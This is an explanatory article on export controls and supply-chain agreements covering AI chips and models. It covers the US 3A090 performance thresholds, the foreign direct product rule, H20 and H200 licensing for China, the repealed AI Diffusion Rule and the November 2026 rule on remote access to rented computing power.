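# Export controls and supply-chain pacts on AI chips and models between the United States, Europe and allied states

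## What does AI depend on, and where can a government cut off supply?

Export controls are rules that forbid sending goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models, mainly to keep the most capable ones out of China. Hardly any of these chips are wholly American. A Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory, so the controls work only if other governments cooperate or if American law can reach firms on their territory. Washington has also sought agreements with its partners, including Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. The whole industry needs the Dutch machine maker, but European users get much of their AI from American providers.

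Statutes and the texts of the pacts largely show what governments restrict and what they have promised one another. Who can withhold a product from whom depends on who makes it.

### From the user back to the mine

When a lawyer in Lyon asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract, the text travels over a network to a model, a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer has set by training on data. The best-known developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. United Nations University counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, but computing power is more concentrated than those numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6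 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million), but the five estimates add up to around a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at 17.1 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, which run data centres and sell computing time. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter. Chinese companies hold just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing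 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. These figures don't show where the chips are, because an American company can own a data centre in Ireland or Malaysia. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but its count doesn't distinguish a small server hall from a giant AI campus.

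Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the data-centre chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own use, account for much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Chip designers depend on specialised software for laying out circuits, which comes mainly from American firms such as Synopsys and from Germany's Siemens.

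Nvidia owns no factories that can make its processors. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and the largest by far is TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research reports that TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for China's SMIC. TrendForce, another market tracker, put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Both figures understate TSMC's importance to AI because they include simpler chips for cars and household goods. TSMC has about 90% of world capacity in the advanced processes that AI chips need, and Stanford HAI finds that it makes almost every leading AI chip.

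A finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside it so that it can read the model's parameters quickly. Three companies share this market. SK Hynix of South Korea took 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein has estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter. It hardly matters to a government which of the two is ahead, because both are Korean. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, using a process it calls CoWoS.

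Making any of these chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines and is the only supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Nikon and Canon of Japan make older types. Japan is also a strong supplier of the ultra-pure chemicals and other machinery that chip factories use.

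China dominates the supply of minerals at the start of the chain, unlike the later stages, where the United States and its allies are stronger. It accounts for 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of its refining, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Rare earths mostly go into strong magnets for motors and precision equipment rather than into processors, so their link to AI is indirect. Gallium and germanium, whose supply China also dominates, are more closely tied to the electronics industry, and Beijing placed export controls on both in 2023.

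### Why few suppliers give a government leverage

A firm with ten possible suppliers can manage if one stops selling, but a firm with only one has to do without or wait years for somebody to build a substitute. Whoever can give orders to that single supplier can therefore set conditions. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the semiconductor supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market, and each could be used to apply this kind of pressure.

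But governments never use most of them as instruments of policy, and market share alone does not explain which ones they do use. A government also needs authority over the supplier. TSMC's 75% share gives leverage first to Taiwan's government. The United States has power over the company through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, and South Korea's government has primary authority over the suppliers of most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. No single government controls the whole chain, but the United States comes closest, with authority over the leading model developers, the largest cloud providers and the main chip designer.

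The effect of a supply cut also depends on how much of a stage's output AI already uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four biggest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. If the supply of advanced wafers fell by a tenth, well-funded chip designers could in principle outbid the makers of phones and laptops, whereas a similar fall in high-bandwidth memory would affect AI almost exclusively. A partial shortage of TSMC's wafers in 2025 would therefore have constrained AI less than a partial shortage of this memory, even though wafers were the tightest point in the chain judged by market share alone.

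Cutting off supply also hurts the side that does it, because sellers lose revenue and buyers start looking for alternatives. Chinese chipmakers took nearly 41% of their home market for AI accelerator cards in 2025, against 55% for Nvidia, according to figures from the market researcher IDC. The Decoder attributes the shift to tighter American controls and Beijing's push for domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' stated specifications. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards and 812,000 Huawei cards, unless many of the Nvidia cards were weak. By either measure, Washington has less to withhold from China than it used to.

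The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the American decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that newer generations had already surpassed, as a response to this erosion. In its view, Washington now sells older chips, uses the revenue to fund the next generation, and tries to keep China six to 18 months behind. The institute also offers a less strategic explanation, that the decision was a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the two may both be true. It does not accept the argument that sales keep China dependent on Nvidia's software, because Chinese developers build systems that mix several makes of chip and can switch between them within months.

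China's leverage over minerals looks more durable. Many countries have ore but lack refining capacity on China's scale. The institute expects other countries to depend on China for some technologies, chemical inputs and know-how for at least another decade, even if they build their own plants.

### What a supplier can still stop after delivery

Leverage also depends on what the buyer already has. ASML cannot take back a lithography machine once it is installed in a Chinese factory, and the factory can keep using it. But the machine needs spare parts, software and visits from ASML's engineers. A government that requires licences for these can slowly make the machine less productive, though this pressure weakens as the owner learns to do its own repairs.

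An installed AI chip can run for years without its designer's help, so a ban limits growth in a country's computing capacity but leaves its existing chips working. Those chips quickly lose relative value, however. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, a country that held a tenth of the total and could buy no more chips would hold about 3% a year later. Even without smuggling, a company can avoid the controls by using chips in another country over a network (remote access), since no chip crosses a border. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that Chinese capital has gone into data centres in Malaysia and Singapore.

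Whether a government can cut off access to a model depends on how the developer releases it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once the file is on a server abroad, neither the developer nor its government can recall it, and copies spread easily. The developer can withhold only the next version. A *hosted model* stays on the provider's servers, and users send it requests and receive answers. The provider can cut off a customer or a whole country within minutes, leaving them with only the answers they have already received. Hosted models are the easiest part of the supply chain to withhold, and most people who use the strongest models use them in this form.

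Customers who switch to open weights have to accept a model less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that as of October 2026 the best open-weight model in tests of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads it also needs chips to run it, and so still depends on Nvidia and TSMC. Many customers avoid buying chips by using an open-weight model through a cloud provider; Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American clouds offer such models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These customers can still lose access overnight, but they can get the same model from another host or install it on their own hardware, whereas a closed model that is withdrawn has no identical replacement.

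### The vocabulary of export control, and who decides

Under American law, an *export* includes sending technology abroad as well as shipping goods, so emailing a controlled technical drawing from the United States to a colleague in Munich counts. A *re-export* happens when an item under American rules moves from one foreign country to another, for example when a firm in Singapore sells its Nvidia servers to a buyer in Malaysia. American controls still apply to the servers, so the Singaporean firm may need permission from the US government even if no American takes part in the sale. EU law generally stops applying to goods once they have left the Union, though a European licence can set conditions on what the buyer does with them.

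A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague there, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

A *licence* is the government's permission for a particular transaction, with a named item, buyer and use. Officials can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and a slow answer can lose the exporter the sale just as a refusal would. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. For recipients, the United States keeps the *Entity List*, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. The United States added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in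 January 2025, but people outside China can still download its models because the list restricts only what is sent to a company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the list. It also writes the rules, issues licences and investigates violations. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications with BIS and can object, and the White House can overrule them all, but exporters deal only with BIS and its rules.

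The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets common procedures and a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and it binds all 27 member states directly. A member state may also control items that are not on the list if it sees a threat to public security. National authorities decide on individual licences. ASML therefore applies to the Dutch government when it wants to ship a controlled machine to China, and the European Commission cannot grant or refuse the licence.

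## How do US controls on AI chips work, and why do they bind firms abroad?

US export law sorts controlled goods into numbered classes, and the class for AI chips is 3A090. Whether a processor falls in this class depends on how much computation it can do and how much chip area it needs to do it. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send these chips to China and certain other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the licence requirement covers Nvidia's processors even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

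### The arithmetic of 3A090

The wording stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which kept the performance thresholds that BIS had set for processors in October 2023. BIS changed some of the surrounding rules in November 2026, but its summary of those changes mentions no new thresholds. The test uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

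TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip, in square millimetres

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition, the steps that make up nearly all of an AI model's work. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same at both lengths, and where the scores differ, the higher one counts. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. The rule ignores the doubled figure often advertised in brochures, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped.

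Paragraph a of the entry covers the strongest chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers a lower band of chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters of data-centre chips in this lower band may be able to use a licence exception, under which they notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor.

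Nvidia's published specifications are enough to work out where its chips fall:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | none |

The H100 scores more than three times the upper threshold. The H20 scores 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2, the level at which the controls would have covered it despite that score.

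### Chips built to fit the rule

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the limits of the 2023 rule, as it had done with earlier chips under the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, in a similar way.

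The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. The new criteria dropped connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. They also added density to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each score under 4,800, for the customer to link together.

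A designer can still get under the density limit by making the chip larger than its performance requires. At the H20's performance score, the chip has to cover at least 740 square millimetres to stay below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia used the full-size H100 die and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which makes the H20 expensive for its performance. Adding cheap silicon with older transistor designs would not help, because the formula counts only the area made with modern ones.

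TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from memory. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it poor for training large models, but it is good at running them because it reads from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the original H100. BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth when it wrote a new licensing policy for China in January 2026.

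Chipmakers usually design chips to fit export limits, but that policy's limits fit chips that already existed. It covers processors with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so it only just fits. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well over both limits.

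### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US rules cover exports and re-exports of American goods, as well as foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25%. These provisions alone would not reliably cover a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a customer in Asia, because it may contain no American parts.

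The foreign direct product rule fills the gap because it applies based on how a product was made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written many versions of the rule. Its summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), sets out each version as a combination of an American input, a foreign product and a destination or user. Suppose engineers in California design an H200, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a dealer in Germany wants to sell it to a company in Shanghai.

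1. The dealer checks the class. With a TPP of 15,824, the chip belongs in 3A090.a.
2. The dealer then asks whether the chip is the "direct product" of American technology. Either of two facts is enough. One is that controlled American technology or software went directly into making it, such as the Californian design. The other is that it came out of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology, and TSMC's production lines use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all of them Californian.
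3. The destination has to be within the rule's scope. The version for advanced computing applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that BIS kept this scope in November 2026. The chip is therefore under American jurisdiction.
4. Jurisdiction alone does not mean that the sale needs a licence, a distinction that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) drew when it gathered the rules into one place. The dealer still has to look up the class, destination and buyer. A sale to an ordinary French company would generally need no licence. The sale to Shanghai does.

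The dealer would almost certainly not get the license. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the relaxed policy of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States. If the same H200 goes to China from anywhere else, officials start from a presumption of denial.

The factory test also matters when no American designs the chip. If a company in Shanghai designs its own AI processor and sends the files to TSMC, TSMC cannot simply take the order, because the chip would be made in a factory full of American machines. A foundry may not know how a customer's design will perform, so BIS requires it to presume that any logic chip made with roughly the past decade's technology (the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer) is a 3A090.a data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise.

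A foundry can overcome the presumption if a designer approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vouches for the chip's performance. It can also package the chip itself outside China and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or rely on an approved packaging company for the same attestation. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removed some of these options for designers based in countries where AI chips need a licence.

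US chip controls bind foreign firms mainly because the United States can cut off their American supplies. BIS can also impose fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but these mainly threaten people and assets that American courts can reach. BIS can put a foreign firm on the Entity List or ban exports to it, and a foundry that could no longer buy American machines, spare parts or design software could not keep its most advanced lines running for long. The controls work as long as nobody can run a leading-edge factory without American equipment.

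In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tested the foreign direct product rule on Huawei by extending it to chips that foreign factories made for the company. TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei, which had been its second-largest customer. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS reused that approach in 2022 against Chinese organisations it linked to advanced computing and weapons programmes. It had versions for Russia and Belarus ready within a day of the invasion of Ukraine. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added more versions and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, which matter most to Samsung and SK Hynix.

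### What Washington has allowed China to buy

BIS steadily tightened its controls from October 2022 to early 2025. It controlled the A100 and H100 in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023, and memory stacks sold separately in December 2024. The H20 remained the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally import.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence too. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change, but Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the government reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. In August it emerged that Nvidia would hand over 15% of the revenue in return. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter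 to October 2025. Such policy reversals are easy because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect.

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China, with 25% going to the US government, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

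The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It did not abolish the licence. Officials now judge each application for China on its merits, where before they had presumed refusal, if the applicant meets a long list of conditions:

- The chip is under the two performance limits and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
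- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for chips of the same or a newer generation for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- The buyer is not a prohibited military user, screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. The applicant also has to list remote users from China and six other countries, Russia and Iran among them.
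- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States.

The cap of one half ties China's allowance to American demand for an ageing chip, so the allowance stops growing once American customers have moved on to newer models. The laboratory condition also means that a chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government used this detour to collect its 25% as a tariff. It probably did so because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

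BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li reported the same week that more Chinese buyers had licences but that both governments were still scrutinising deliveries (2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

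China also required import licences, which it granted case by case. In August it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That condition appears to conflict with the January rule, under which US officials presume refusal when a Chinese company wants chips for a site abroad, though they can depart from that presumption.

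Sales then picked up but stopped again almost immediately. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. On 16 November BIS had filed its new rule on remote access and on exports to five further countries. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually for a regulator's announcement of its own rule, attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

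As of early December 2026, the January licensing policy still appears to be in place, since the November rule's summary does not mention repealing it. But Nvidia is not using it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". His remark reads more like a judgement about politics than a response to a specific legal ban.

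### Does withholding the chips work?

The US government justifies the controls by citing military concerns and the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced models could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, improve its conventional weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

The Chinese military appears to want American chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Silicon Twist* (2022), identified 97 AI chips in military purchase records from 2020 and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them. But 97 is a tiny number, and no plausible export control will stop an army from buying a few hundred processors for drones or radar through middlemen, or buying Huawei's instead.

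The case that the controls work is stronger for training frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips, because that many are much harder to acquire unnoticed than a small number. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem. Liang had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power is also consistent with a real shortage.

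It is less clear how much of that shortage the controls caused. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a company that sells data-centre services, says the controls widened the gap between the two countries. But American cloud companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, so the gap would have grown somewhat without any controls. A shortage of chips also does not necessarily make models much weaker, since the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best closed ones by only months on tests of cyber capability.

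Opponents of the controls point first to lost sales. Technopolis News quotes Huang telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Kessler had made a milder version of the argument in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the H200 rule, which said that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The idea is that sales pay for research and keep developers on Nvidia's software.

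This claim is weak when applied to Nvidia's present finances. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that quarterly revenue rose 103% and that the company expects $130 billion in the next quarter with nothing from China. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2% of the total. Even the $50 billion a year that Huang once predicted for the whole Chinese AI market would be about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue at the current rate. While memory and packaging remain scarce, Nvidia will usually find other buyers for the processors it cannot sell in China. Losing Chinese sales would begin to hurt the company if demand in other countries fell.

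The more serious objection is that the controls push Chinese companies to replace US chips with domestic ones. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy domestic AI chips, which were slower and came with worse software. The controls gave them a reason, and their orders finance the next designs from Huawei and its rivals. The best single piece of evidence is IDC's estimate that Chinese makers supplied nearly 41% of the home market in 2025. James concluded in August that the H200 had arrived too late to win the market back.

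Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and it held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had allowed them. This weakens the argument for selling China these chips more than it weakens the argument against having imposed controls. The controls may well have sped up China's switch to domestic chips, but lifting them no longer reverses it, because the Chinese government now protects its own chipmakers from Nvidia.

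The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Many supporters of the controls believe that the next few years of AI development matter far more than the years after. If so, slowing China now is worth facing a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If the contest is a long one, the delay looks less worthwhile. How fast China can replace foreign chips with its own depends heavily on the machines its factories can get, and the most important of those come from the Netherlands and Japan.

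## How are the chip rules applied in allied countries, and how well do they hold?

A company in an EU country can generally buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence. In early 2025 an American rule was about to end that freedom for seventeen of the EU's 27 members, but Washington dropped it two days before companies had to comply. The American rule that now matters most to European data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, requires operators to get permission from BIS to rent a lot of computing power to a Chinese-owned company.

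### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places it in a series of chip controls from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Trump's. The rule extended licence requirements from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world, but exempted some buyers depending on which of three groups their country belonged to.

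The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy as many chips as they liked. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusals. All other countries were in a middle group, with a limit on chips per country. This group included the other 17 EU members, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece.

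The limit was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025, 2026 and 2027 together. An H100 scores 15,824, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had twice that many in a single data centre in Memphis by the end of 2024. Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so the allowance would have covered 22,000 of them for a whole country over three years.

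Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the limit. Data centres built by large cloud companies that BIS had vetted were also exempt, provided the companies came from a favoured country, kept at least 75% of their computing power in favoured countries and put no more than 7% in any one other country. Microsoft could therefore have built a very large site near Warsaw, while a Polish rival would have had to share the national allowance with other Polish buyers or apply to BIS for a larger one of its own, which required a security review. The rule was meant to keep chips away from China, but it would also have pushed central European customers towards American clouds.

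The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also protested. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market. EU law lets a German firm send servers to Poland as freely as to Bavaria, but the American rule would have required a licence or an exception for the shipment to Poland.

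The strongest argument for the rule was that smugglers move to whichever country has no controls, and a worldwide system would leave no such country. That worry was reasonable for Malaysia but much harder to justify for Portugal, and the smuggling cases that have become public since then run mostly through Asia.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally repealed it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies, and adds that the promised replacement stayed undefined, so exporters were unsure during those 18 months which parts of the rule still applied. The repeal also removed the control class for model weights, which would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models.

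Sales of AI chips now depend on an older set of country lists. Japanese, South Korean and most European buyers need no licence unless they have a Chinese parent company or the seller knows that the chips are going somewhere forbidden. The EU has promised to buy American chips as part of a trade deal. Buyers in Gulf states need licences, which Washington has negotiated deal by deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each permission is well above the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country.

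One reason for this generosity is electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that large AI sites need gigawatts of power and that grid connections in the United States can take years. The Gulf states have energy and money, and Washington can attach conditions to each licence. But negotiated licences are less predictable for buyers than a published quota, even a small one.

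### Renting chips that a company may not import

A Chinese developer that cannot import Nvidia's Blackwell chips has been able to use them remotely instead. A Malaysian company buys the chips and installs them in a data centre in Johor. An engineer in Hangzhou logs in, uploads code and training data, and downloads the finished model some weeks later, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

BIS itself had said that its rules did not cover this kind of arrangement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014, years before anybody needed tens of thousands of processors to train a model. Ordinary commercial rental stayed legal, but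 a Chinese company could not own the chips abroad without a licence, and BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese military or weapons programmes could break existing law.

The lack of limits on rentals made the limits on purchases look odd. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, notes that H200 licences reportedly allowed each Chinese customer to buy up to 75,000 chips, while nothing limited how many newer and better Blackwells the same customer could rent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that US officials were mapping the rentals by August, and links the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that drew attention to the practice.

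Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much computing power they rent abroad. Analysts can estimate China's chip purchases and production fairly well, but rentals leave no customs record. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites South China Morning Post figures equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is roughly right, Chinese companies now rent about as much computing power abroad as they owned at the end of 2025, which was a little under 1 million H100s on Epoch AI's numbers.

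There is a serious case for letting Chinese developers rent chips. The American government can order a cloud provider to cut off a customer, but it can do nothing about a chip in Shenzhen. Rental income also goes to companies outside China, and developers who can rent good chips have less reason to settle for Huawei's. But this case assumes that somebody knows who the customers are and that Washington would really cut them off, and neither was true in an unregulated market with many small providers in several countries.

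### The rule of November 2026

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill from the New York Republican Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) recounts. The administration acted before the Senate did, with a rule that needs no new statute. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental service, by requiring a licence to send them to a data centre that will rent them out in a certain way.

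The text by the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" in government documents. It covers the processors in class 3A090 and the computers that contain them, but not memory sold separately. Anybody who exports, re-exports or transfers such items within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials decide each application on its merits.

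"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is around 330 chips for the B200. That is small by current standards but not trivial. DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open-weight models of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 758 such chips.

The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese developer might therefore try renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work quite well for answering users' questions, since each request needs only a few chips, but it would be of little use for training a single large model, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and would then count as linked. So the rule is likely to limit training more than everyday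 use. It also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them.

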